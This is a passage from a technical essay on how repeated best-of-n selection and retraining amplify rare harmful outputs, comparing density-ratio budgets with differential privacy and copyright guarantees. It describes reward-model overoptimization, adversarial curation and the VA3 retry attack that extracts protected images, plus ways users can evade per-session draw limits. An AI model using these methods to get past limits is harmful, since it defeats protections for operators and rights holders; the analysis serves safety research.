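Suppose training is perfect, so that single draws from the new model follow the best-of-n distribution exactly. Let u be the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below some threshold. After one round, an output scores below that threshold with probability u^n. In the second round, all n candidates come from the new model, so the best of them scores below the threshold with probability (u^n)^n = u^(n²). After t rounds the probability is u^(n^t), the same as for best-of-n^t on the original model. If the developer changes the score between rounds, the result is no longer exactly best-of-n^t, but each round still multiplies any output's probability by at most n, so t rounds multiply it by at most n^t.

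Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024. The table shows what happens to a top-ranked harmful output with a base rate of one in 10,000.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent on the original model | Chance of the harmful output | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One draw | 0.01% | – | 0 |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.04% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
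| 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.16% | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 0.64% | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 4.55 |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 9.7% | 0.64 | 5.93 |

Each round looks like a mild fourfold shift, but together the rounds make the harmful output almost a thousand times as common. Two more rounds would raise its share to 81 per cent. A developer who tests 1,000 answers after each round has a 67 per cent chance of seeing nothing harmful after the first round and a 20 per cent chance after the second. By the third round, the test would almost certainly find harmful answers, but only if the judges can recognize the harm.

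A manager who pools answers without retraining has to generate all 1,024 candidates. Retraining for five rounds takes only 20 draws per training prompt, and the finished model needs one draw per answer. The raw-draw limit still holds, but p must be the new model's rate of harm. Using the original model's p could underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 1,024.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

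*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trains language models to give best-of-n answers in a single draw. Its objective is the *Jeffreys divergence*, a weighted sum of two KL divergences between the trained model and best-of-n. The first averages over best-of-n's outputs and is large if the model rarely gives answers that best-of-n returns. Drawing n candidates and training the model on the winner reduces it. The second averages over the model's own outputs and is large if the model gives answers that best-of-n would almost never return. Reducing the second is equivalent to reinforcement learning with ln u as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1), because the best-of-n density is proportional to e^((n−1)·ln u).

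The method estimates each answer's score quantile by generating other answers to the same prompt and calculating the share that score no higher. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues used 16 such answers in training and 32 in evaluation. Giving the two divergences equal weight reduced both. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as training on the second divergence alone, and more than training on the first alone.

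In the iterated version, the model learns to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from an *anchor*, a copy of the model that the researchers replaced with the current one every 1,000 training steps. The iterated model's reward kept rising after the rewards of models trained to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 sampling from the original had levelled off. Iterating therefore selected more strongly, but with essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original.

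Experiments on Google's Gemma models used best-of-2 with an anchor that moves a little at every step, roughly equivalent to replacing it every 50 steps. If the model fully matched best-of-2 in each 50-step round, 1,000 steps would amount to 20 rounds, or best-of-1,048,576, though actual training may fall short of this. On Gemma 7B, the method had a better trade-off between reward and KL than a standard reinforcement learning method at four penalty strengths. These comparisons measure average reward and average drift, not how much more likely a rare output has become.

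In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues minimize only the divergence averaged over the model's own outputs. They estimate the quantiles before training starts, and n is a number in the objective, so raising it requires no extra draws. They tested the method on film reviews, scored by a classifier's probability that a review was positive. Their method produced half of the runs with the best trade-offs between KL and win rate, and half of those with the best trade-offs between KL and average reward. On both measures, this was more than any of the three other training methods in the comparison. Training on best-of-n winners gave a poor trade-off.

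In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts with n = 100, they scored the results with a larger reward model not used in training. Their method came closest to best-of-100, which still scored higher at every sampling temperature.

### What a finite sample misses

These gaps suggest that real training selects less strongly than the ideal formula predicts, at least on average. The far tail is harder to assess because the samples contain so few answers from it. Amini and colleagues checked their quantile estimates on 5,000 prompts, comparing smaller samples with samples of 600 answers. With 5 answers, the two estimates differed detectably for 6 per cent of prompts, and with 250 they differed detectably for none. But the test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and an error confined to the top 0.1 per cent can produce a gap of at most 0.001. An answer that outscores all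 250 gets an estimated quantile of 1, whether its true quantile is 0.997 or 0.999999.

If n is much larger than M, the number of answers used to make the estimate, the training target is close to a quantilizer. It keeps everything that outscores the best of the M answers, typically about the top 1/M. Coarse estimates can therefore limit selection by accident, and smoothing them can remove this limit. For the summaries, Amini and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to estimates from 200 answers, so the shape of the curve determines the reward for the highest scores.

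The training data have the same problem. Suppose a model is trained on 5,000 best-of-4 winners, and a top-ranked harmful output has a base rate of one in a million. About 98 per cent of such training sets will not contain the output. The other 2 per cent will usually contain one copy, which is 0.02 per cent of the data, or 200 times the base rate. The average increase across many training sets is fourfold, as the formula predicts, but any single set contains either no copies or far more than four times the base rate. Once the output is in the data, later rounds amplify it from this higher level.

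That calculation assumes the model reproduces its training data exactly. A neural network also generalizes, so training may make an output that isn't in the data more likely because it resembles the selected outputs.

### When users do the selecting

Selection can also feed into training without anyone choosing n. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged images, and any developer can train on it.

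Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modelled this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees K outputs and picks one, choosing each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the user's reward for that output. This is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1. The next model learns the distribution of the picks, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies an output's probability by less than K. If K = 4 and a rare kind of image has a reward 1 higher than everything else, its share grows by a factor of 1.9 per round while it remains rare, so after ten rounds it is about 600 times as common.

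To prove that reward rises, Ferbach and colleagues work with w = e^r. For any K outputs, the expected w of the user's pick exceeds their plain average by

Σ (w_i − w_j)² / (K · Σ w_i)

where the upper sum runs over all pairs. This is never negative and is zero only when all the rewards are equal. Averaging over the draws shows that expected w rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(w) / w_max

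where w_max is the highest possible value. Expected w can never exceed w_max, so the total of all these rises is finite, and the variance must shrink to zero. They also prove that expected w approaches w_max, so the model eventually produces almost nothing but outputs with the highest reward.

If the original model gives top-reward outputs with probability q, the end state of repeated selection and training is the original distribution restricted to those outputs, which is exactly a q-quantilizer. Nobody chooses q, as in a loop that retries until a checker accepts. If one output in a million has the top reward, the density ratio relative to the original model approaches a million.

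The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They simulated users who preferred aeroplanes, and within ten rounds the model's output collapsed to aeroplanes. They then rewarded images that a classifier recognized with high confidence, whatever their class. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward rose before levelling off.

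### How much original data limits the drift

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in original data can limit the density ratio for any number of rounds. Let s be the share of the training data that consists of selected outputs, with the rest coming from the original distribution. If no output is more than R times as likely as it was originally, then after another round none is more than (1 − s) + s·K·R times as likely. When s is below 1/K, repeating this step never takes the ratio above

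(1 − s) / (1 − s·K)

With four candidates, the limit is 1.5 if selected outputs make up 10 per cent of the data, 4 at 20 per cent and 19 at 24 per cent. At 25 per cent or more there is no guarantee.

The protection gives up much of the improvement in score. Suppose users always pick the top-scoring of four outputs, and selected outputs make up 20 per cent of the training data. The mean score quantile then settles at 0.575, with a largest density ratio of 4. A single best-of-4 selection from the original model has the same largest density ratio but a mean score quantile of 0.80.

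The limit holds even if users pick outputs maliciously, but they can use the whole permitted increase to do harm. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against malicious picks.

Users' tastes may also change with what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted simulated users' preferences slightly towards the model's average output after each round. When they trained only on selected images and started with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Starting with a preference for cats produced a similar shift towards cats. When 90 per cent of the training images in each round were real, the image classes stayed close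 to even proportions in both runs.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough original data, training reaches the same end state from any starting point. But at the selection strength in these runs, the proof applies only if selected outputs make up less than about one part in ten billion of the data, so the experiments, not the proof, support using a mixture with 90 per cent original data. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

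They also found that they could use less original data if they chose it to favour four classes they wanted to protect. This kept each of those classes above 8 per cent of the output, even though two thirds of the training data were selected images. The method works only for properties a designer can name in advance, so it doesn't protect against an unknown cost.

### Measuring from the original model

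A per-round limit is weak because each round is measured from the previous one, not from the original model. In the best-of-4 example, each round has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the one before. Five rounds add up to 3.2 nats, but the final model is 5.9 nats from the original. The per-round figures average over each round's outputs, while the total averages over the final outputs, which come mostly from the part of the ranking that every round favoured. Max-divergence does add up to the total in this example, since five rounds at ln 4 give ln 1,024. The extra KL penalty that Sessa and colleagues tested on Gemma also measures distance from the moving anchor, so it slows the drift but doesn't cap the total.

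A weak pull towards the original model can fail too. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied iterated best-of-n in which each round multiplies powers of the densities of the best-of-n output, the current model and the original. They prove that the process converges to a balance between the logarithm of the win rate and β times the KL divergence from the original. If scores are smooth and β is above 1, substituting the best-of-m density into their update shows that the process ends at best-of-m with m = β/(β − 1). This gives best-of-2 for β = 2 and best-of-11 for β = 1.1. If β is 1 or less, m keeps growing until the model runs out of higher-scoring answers.

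As a safeguard, a developer can measure every round against the original base distribution by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and multiplying together the limits for all the rounds so far. The developer can also check training by comparing the trained and frozen models' probabilities for sampled outputs, although the sample will usually miss the rarest outputs. A total limit of 16 allows only two rounds of best-of-4, which bring the mean score quantile to 0.94, whereas five rounds would bring it to 0.999.

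Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar drawback in four rounds of reinforcement learning on a small language model. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and each round included new preference labels and a new proxy reward model. Restarting every round from the original model was robust but limited how much training could improve it. Other starting points often left the model unable to recover from early overoptimization. One alternative started each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing models and measured the KL penalty from that blend, so the reference point drifted.

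A developer who restarts from the original model can still use the preference data from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues got much better results when they trained each new reward model on the data from all the rounds so far. If a developer uses such a reward model to rank n fresh candidates from the original model, the density ratio stays at or below n, no matter how many rounds of feedback the reward model was trained on.

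## Budgets for repeated use: differential privacy and copyright guarantees

When a developer measures each round of training against the original model, a fixed limit on the density ratio acts as a budget, and every selection uses up part of it. Differential privacy uses a limit of the same form to restrict how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. Near access-freeness uses one to restrict how much likelier a model is to output a copyrighted work than a model trained without it. Researchers in both fields have studied how repeated use affects these limits.

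### A ratio bound that runs both ways

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and receives a running count of employees in prenatal care. A single count reveals little about anyone, but if the count rises on the day a woman joins the firm, the employer can guess that she is receiving prenatal care. Adding random noise to each count hides the change.

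Differential privacy makes this protection precise. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every output y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ≤ e^ε

Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any output at most 10.5 per cent more likely, with no exceptions. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) defines pure differential privacy as a max-divergence of at most ε between the outputs on neighbouring datasets, taken in either order.

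A quantilizer limits how much more likely an output can become, but not how much less likely. It gives every output below its cut a probability of zero, so the max-divergence in the other direction is infinite. This doesn't matter when the aim is to limit harm, because harmful outputs can safely become rarer. But it would break a privacy guarantee, because if some output never occurs when a person's record is in the data, seeing that output proves that the record is absent.

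### Adding up the logarithms

*Basic composition* is the simplest rule for repeated analyses. For independent analyses, the probability ratios multiply and their logarithms add, as they do for an agent that selects at every step. If the analyses have privacy-loss bounds ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k, their total privacy loss is at most the sum of these bounds.

Steinke shows that no better rule holds for every output. His example releases k numbers, each with noise from a Laplace distribution. The combined ratio reaches its limit only if all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^−k, or about once in a thousand releases when k = 10. He argues that such rare outputs are negligible in practice and should not dominate the analysis. The usual remedy is a second parameter, δ, which sets how much probability the guarantee may ignore. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for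 all neighbours and every set S of outputs,

P[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) in S] + δ

Steinke suggests values such as ε ≈ 1 and δ ≤ 10^-6. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) compares the two ways of adding up ε over repeated analyses. Under basic composition, the total ε for k analyses grows in proportion to k. Under *advanced composition*, which accepts an additional failure probability δ′, it grows roughly as √(k·ln(1/δ′)) when each ε is small. The growth is slower because the log ratios vary from one analysis to the next, so their sum rarely gets close to its maximum.

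### Ten steps of best-of-2

The same idea applies to an agent that picks the better of two candidates at each of ten steps. The worst-case factor is 2^10 = 1,024. To find out how often a run comes near it, start with the density of best-of-2, which is 2u at score quantile u. The log density ratio of one choice is therefore ln 2 + ln u. The returned candidate falls below quantile v with probability v², so −ln u exceeds t with probability e^(−2t). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/2. Over ten steps, the log density ratio of the whole run is

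L = 10·ln 2 − S

where S is the sum of ten independent variables of this kind. L can't exceed 6.93, but it averages 1.93, which corresponds to a factor of only 7. It exceeds 5, a factor of e^5 or about 148, only if S is below 1.93. Doubling S gives a gamma variable with shape 10, which is below 3.86 as often as a Poisson variable with mean 3.86 is at least 10. That probability is 0.65 per cent.

A factor of 148 therefore holds with δ = 0.65 per cent. Steinke's exact formula gives a smaller δ because it subtracts the part of the probability of those unusual runs that the factor of 148 already covers. Those runs make up 0.0035 per cent of base runs, and 148 times that is 0.52 per cent, which leaves δ = 0.13 per cent. This exact δ is the E_M-divergence that Sriraman and Block use, with M = 148. The calculation also holds when steps depend on one another, because each quantile is measured among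 the candidates available at that step.

| Base probability of harm | Limit from the factor of 1,024 | Limit from the factor of 148 plus δ | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 10.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| One in a million | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.033% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 0.00006% |

For a harm with a base rate of one in 10,000, tolerating δ lowers the limit more than sixfold. For a harm with a base rate of one in a billion, it makes the limit over a thousand times higher, because δ alone is far larger than any probability the harm could reach. Choosing a smaller δ raises the factor. At δ = one in a billion, the same tail calculation gives a factor of about 760, roughly three-quarters of the original 1,024.

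The runs that δ exempts from the bound are also the ones an operator should worry about. Suppose harm requires an action from the top ten per cent of the ranking at every one of the ten steps. The base rate of harm is then 10^-10. Best-of-2 takes such an action 19 per cent of the time, so the probability of harm rises to 0.19^10, or about 6 × 10^-8. That is a 613-fold increase, far above the factor of 148, but the theorem allows it because the probability of harm is still less than δ.

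Longer tasks benefit more from the relaxed limit, but it is still very weak. Over a hundred steps of best-of-2, the worst-case factor is about 10^30, and the factor that holds with δ = 0.65 per cent is about 10^13. The average log ratio rises by 0.19 at every step, so allowing rare exceptions slows the exponential growth but doesn't stop it.

### Meters that stop selection

These theorems fix the ε and δ of each analysis in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) lets an analyst choose the next analysis, and its ε and δ, after seeing earlier results. A *privacy filter* starts with a total budget for ε and δ and adds up the values from each analysis. It returns "continue" while both sums are within budget and "halt" once either goes over. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and reports a running bound on the privacy loss.

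*DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool that tracks privacy while a program runs, explains that under basic composition the filter gives the same bound as the ordinary theorem, even when each step's privacy loss is chosen along the way. Under advanced composition, the constants are slightly worse.

An agent that limits the product of the candidate counts across its selections to M is using a filter with a budget of ln M, and each best-of-n selection uses ln n of that budget. This filter is less disruptive than a privacy filter because the agent can still take single draws from the base distribution after the budget runs out, since ln 1 = 0. When a privacy budget runs out, the analysis has to stop, because any further informative answer would add to the privacy loss.

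An odometer's running total can also depend on which actions were selected. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) distinguishes odometers that use only the procedure from those that also use the realized outputs. For best-of-2, the first kind adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. The second kind could add ln 2 + ln u, where u is the selected action's quantile. An action at quantile 0.7 would then add 0.34 nats, and an action below quantile 0.5 would reduce the total.

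If the agent selects again only while twice the running density ratio is at most M, no run can exceed M, and the guarantee needs no δ. Each selection adds an average of 0.19 nats to the log of the running ratio, so a budget of M = 1,024 allows between 32 and 36 selections on average instead of ten. However, tracking the ratio requires each chosen action's quantile, which takes extra draws to estimate. Small errors near the top hardly matter for best-of-2, whose density ratio is 1.98 at quantile 0.99 and 2 at the very top. For best-of-100, mistaking the top of the ranking for quantile 0.99 would give a recorded ratio of 37 instead of 100.

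### Choosing the best of several private runs

A version of best-of-n arises in differential privacy when a developer trains several models on sensitive data using different settings, each with ε-differential privacy, and releases the one that scores highest. Liu and Talwar showed that releasing the best of K such runs is in general only Kε-differentially private.

The loss comes from outputs that selection makes rare. Suppose each training run gives a poor model with probability 0.50 on one dataset and 0.45 on its neighbour. The best of 100 runs is poor only if all 100 are, so the ratio of the two probabilities grows from 1.11 to (0.50/0.45)^100, or about 38,000. A poor result would be extremely unlikely on either dataset, but it would be strong evidence about which one the developer used.

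Liu and Talwar reduced the privacy loss to 2ε by repeating until a run reaches a score fixed in advance. This procedure returns a passing output x with probability p(x)/q, where p(x) is the chance that a single run produces x and q is the chance that it passes. Changing one person's record changes p(x) and q by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). When no target score is available, they stop after a random number of runs and release the best output so far, with a privacy loss of 3ε.

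In the example, if the number of runs follows a geometric distribution with mean 100, the final model is poor with probability 0.99 per cent on the first dataset and 0.81 per cent on the second. The ratio is only 1.22 because most poor results now occur when the number of runs happens to be small. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, extended the method to a family of distributions with a shape parameter η, for which the overall privacy parameter is (2 + η)ε. The geometric distribution has η = 1, which gives 3ε, and the logarithmic distribution has η = 0, which gives 2ε.

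These results limit how much selection magnifies a difference between two base distributions, but not the shift that selection itself causes. Papernot and Steinke's general theorem compares the best of a random number of draws from a distribution Q with the best of the same random number from Q′. If Q and Q′ are identical, the selected outputs have the same distribution, and the privacy loss is zero however many draws are made. The top-ranked outputs still become more likely than under Q, by a factor equal to the average number of draws.

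A random number of draws is a poor choice for someone concerned only with harm. A geometric number of draws averaging 100 has the same largest density ratio as ordinary best-of-100, which is 100, but its mean score quantile is 0.963 instead of 0.990.

Using a geometric number of draws could still help an operator whose model changes slightly after an audit. Suppose an update changes no output's probability by more than a factor of e^0.1 in either direction. A harmful output that best-of-100 almost never returned in the audit could become up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely to be returned, though never more than 100 times as likely as under the updated base distribution. With a geometric number of draws, the chance of returning it can rise by a factor of at most e^0.3 (about 1.35).

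### Near access-freeness

Copyright supplies a closer match to the quantilizer's one-sided bound. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model that may have trained on a protected work C with a *safe* model that had no access to C. Their model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work and every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. Adding up over all outputs that substantially resemble C gives

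P(model copies C) ≤ 2^k · P(safe model copies C)

This is Taylor's bound with the safe model as the base distribution, copying as the hidden cost, and 2^k in place of 1/q. Vyas and colleagues contrast it with differential privacy, which also limits how much less likely an output can become and would rule out some of their methods.

One method divides the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these values to sum to 1. Suppose each model recites its own memorized text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution they share. Neither model produces the other's text, so both texts get probability zero in the combined model. Every remaining output is twice as likely as under either original model, so k = 1.

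Another method, a retry loop, draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under one of the safe models. If an output passes with probability ν, the final guarantee is k + log2(1/ν) bits. The second term is added because conditioning on a pass multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/ν. Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data. The loop rejected 3.5 per cent of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture.

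The threshold in that experiment was 500 bits, which would be useless as a limit on most kinds of harm but can be meaningful for copying because the base rate is so small. Vyas and colleagues estimated that a safe model would produce a given image of this size with probability around 2^−7680, so even multiplying that by 2^501 leaves the chance of an exact copy below 2^−7000. A rough copy is more likely, and their estimate doesn't cover it.

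For text, Vyas and colleagues applied the guarantee to each token, so the allowances add up along a string. The average allowance in their larger language model was about 7 per cent of the entropy per token. If a safe model would write a passage with probability 2^−300, that allowance lets the probability rise to about 2^−279. The total allowance grows with the length of the passage, but the safe model's probability of writing it falls much faster. This calculation treats every token as average, which they acknowledge won't strictly hold.

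### Many prompts

The guarantee covers one answer to one prompt. If a user asks N times and copying has to occur within a single answer, the chances of copying add across the N answers, as in the raw-draw limit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that the guarantee fails when a user can assemble a work from several answers.

His construction uses a safe model that outputs random bits. With k = 8, a second model could answer prompt number x with the eight bits of its training data that begin at position x. The safe model outputs those bits with probability 2^−8, so the second model is at most 2^8 times as likely as the safe model to give any answer, which satisfies the definition. A user who asks for one position after another still recovers the entire training set.

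Reducing k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct value of a bit with probability 0.536 instead of 0.5, so a majority vote over about a thousand answers recovers that bit with 99 per cent confidence. Each answer looks almost random, and the training data becomes visible only when the answers are combined, just as ten shortcuts that each look harmless can add up to damage.

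Cohen built these models to break the definition, and he accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. The experimental evidence comes from VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators. The attacker prompts repeatedly and keeps the image closest to a chosen protected work, which is best-of-n with similarity to that work as the score. Cohen reports that this raised the infringement rate from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent with the work's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent with specially designed prompts. About 37 independent attempts would produce the first increase if each had the average 0.40 per cent chance of infringing.

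Cohen considers the single-prompt rates more damaging, since at a rate of 8.52 per cent a few words can make copying likely without any repetition. He also proves that one of the original methods can return a protected work in full when the prompt describes only its ideas. The method's k depends on the prompt, and for such a prompt it becomes too large to protect anything. But VA3's retry loop accepted a fixed percentage of the outputs, whereas Vyas and colleagues had specified a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply.

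Other critics question the comparison with a safe model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Several critics doubt that developers can remove every duplicate, quotation and adaptation of a work from a large dataset. If they can't, the supposedly safe model was also trained on the work, and a bound of 2^k times its copying rate may give no protection, just as a quantilizer's bound may give none when its base distribution is unsafe.

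### Putting the protection into the model

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. He imagines the same user working in a *clean room*, with a model trained without the protected work. Let β be the largest chance that this user copies an excluded work there. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the data gives access to N protected works, the chance of copying in reality is at most

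(e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0, N = 10,000 and β = one in a billion, the limit is about one in 37,000.

The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula because the noise enters during training. Differential privacy survives *post-processing*, meaning that nothing anyone later does with a private algorithm's output can weaken the guarantee. Here the output is the trained model, and every later prompt is post-processing. More prompts may raise β, because a user who tries more often has more chances to copy by accident even in a clean room, but they don't widen the gap between the clean room and reality.

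The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from each protected work. Cohen thinks developers could achieve this for tens of thousands of items, enough to fine-tune a model, but calls it hopeless for the data used to pre-train a large one. He also concedes that nobody, including the user, can check a user's β.

### Who could count the draws

In differential privacy, whoever holds the data can track how much of the privacy budget has been used. Publishing a noisy count uses some of the budget once, however many people read it. Each new answer from a language model, by contrast, is a fresh draw, and the user usually decides how many to request and which to keep.

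Candidates are easiest to count within one session, where the same software generates them and selects among them. That software can enforce a limit of M = 1,024 on a task exactly. But the limit resets each session, so a harm that requires a particular result from each of ten sessions could become up to 1,024^10, or about 10^30, times more likely.

Counting by account would combine those sessions, unless the user opens several accounts or shares the work with other people. The provider also can't see how the answers are used, so a customer who requests 100 product descriptions and uses them all looks much like one who requests 100 and keeps the best. The provider could assume the worst and treat all draws as candidates for selection, but the total number of draws isn't enough to set a limit. Twenty draws allow a density ratio of 20 if the customer picks one answer from all twenty, 1,024 if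 the customer makes ten choices between two, and a maximum of 1,458 if the customer makes six choices among three and one between two. The meter would have to record which answers were alternatives to one another. Repeated prompts give some indication of this, but a customer can reword them.

A provider can count draws across all its accounts, but a strict budget at that level would soon run out. If one draw in a billion is harmful, a one per cent limit on the chance of producing any harmful candidate allows ten million draws. A service that answers a million queries a day with best-of-100 would use them up in less than two and a half hours. An odometer is more realistic here than a filter, because it would track the expected number of harmful candidates without stopping the service. The provider could use that number to decide how much to spend on lowering the base rate or checking outputs.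 Any one provider's count would still miss the draws its customers make through other providers.

Nobody can track the total number of draws from a model whose weights are openly released. Anyone can run the model privately, draw as many candidates as their hardware allows, and fine-tune it so that its base distribution differs from the one the developer tested. Releasing the weights can also remove protection that operates during sampling. Vyas and colleagues point out that their models may contain a full description of the training data, because their guarantee covers only outputs. Cohen's guarantee would survive the release, since it depends on how the developer trained the model and holds whatever the user does with the result. It still covers only copying from that training data, not from other protected works that a user adds through fine-tuning.
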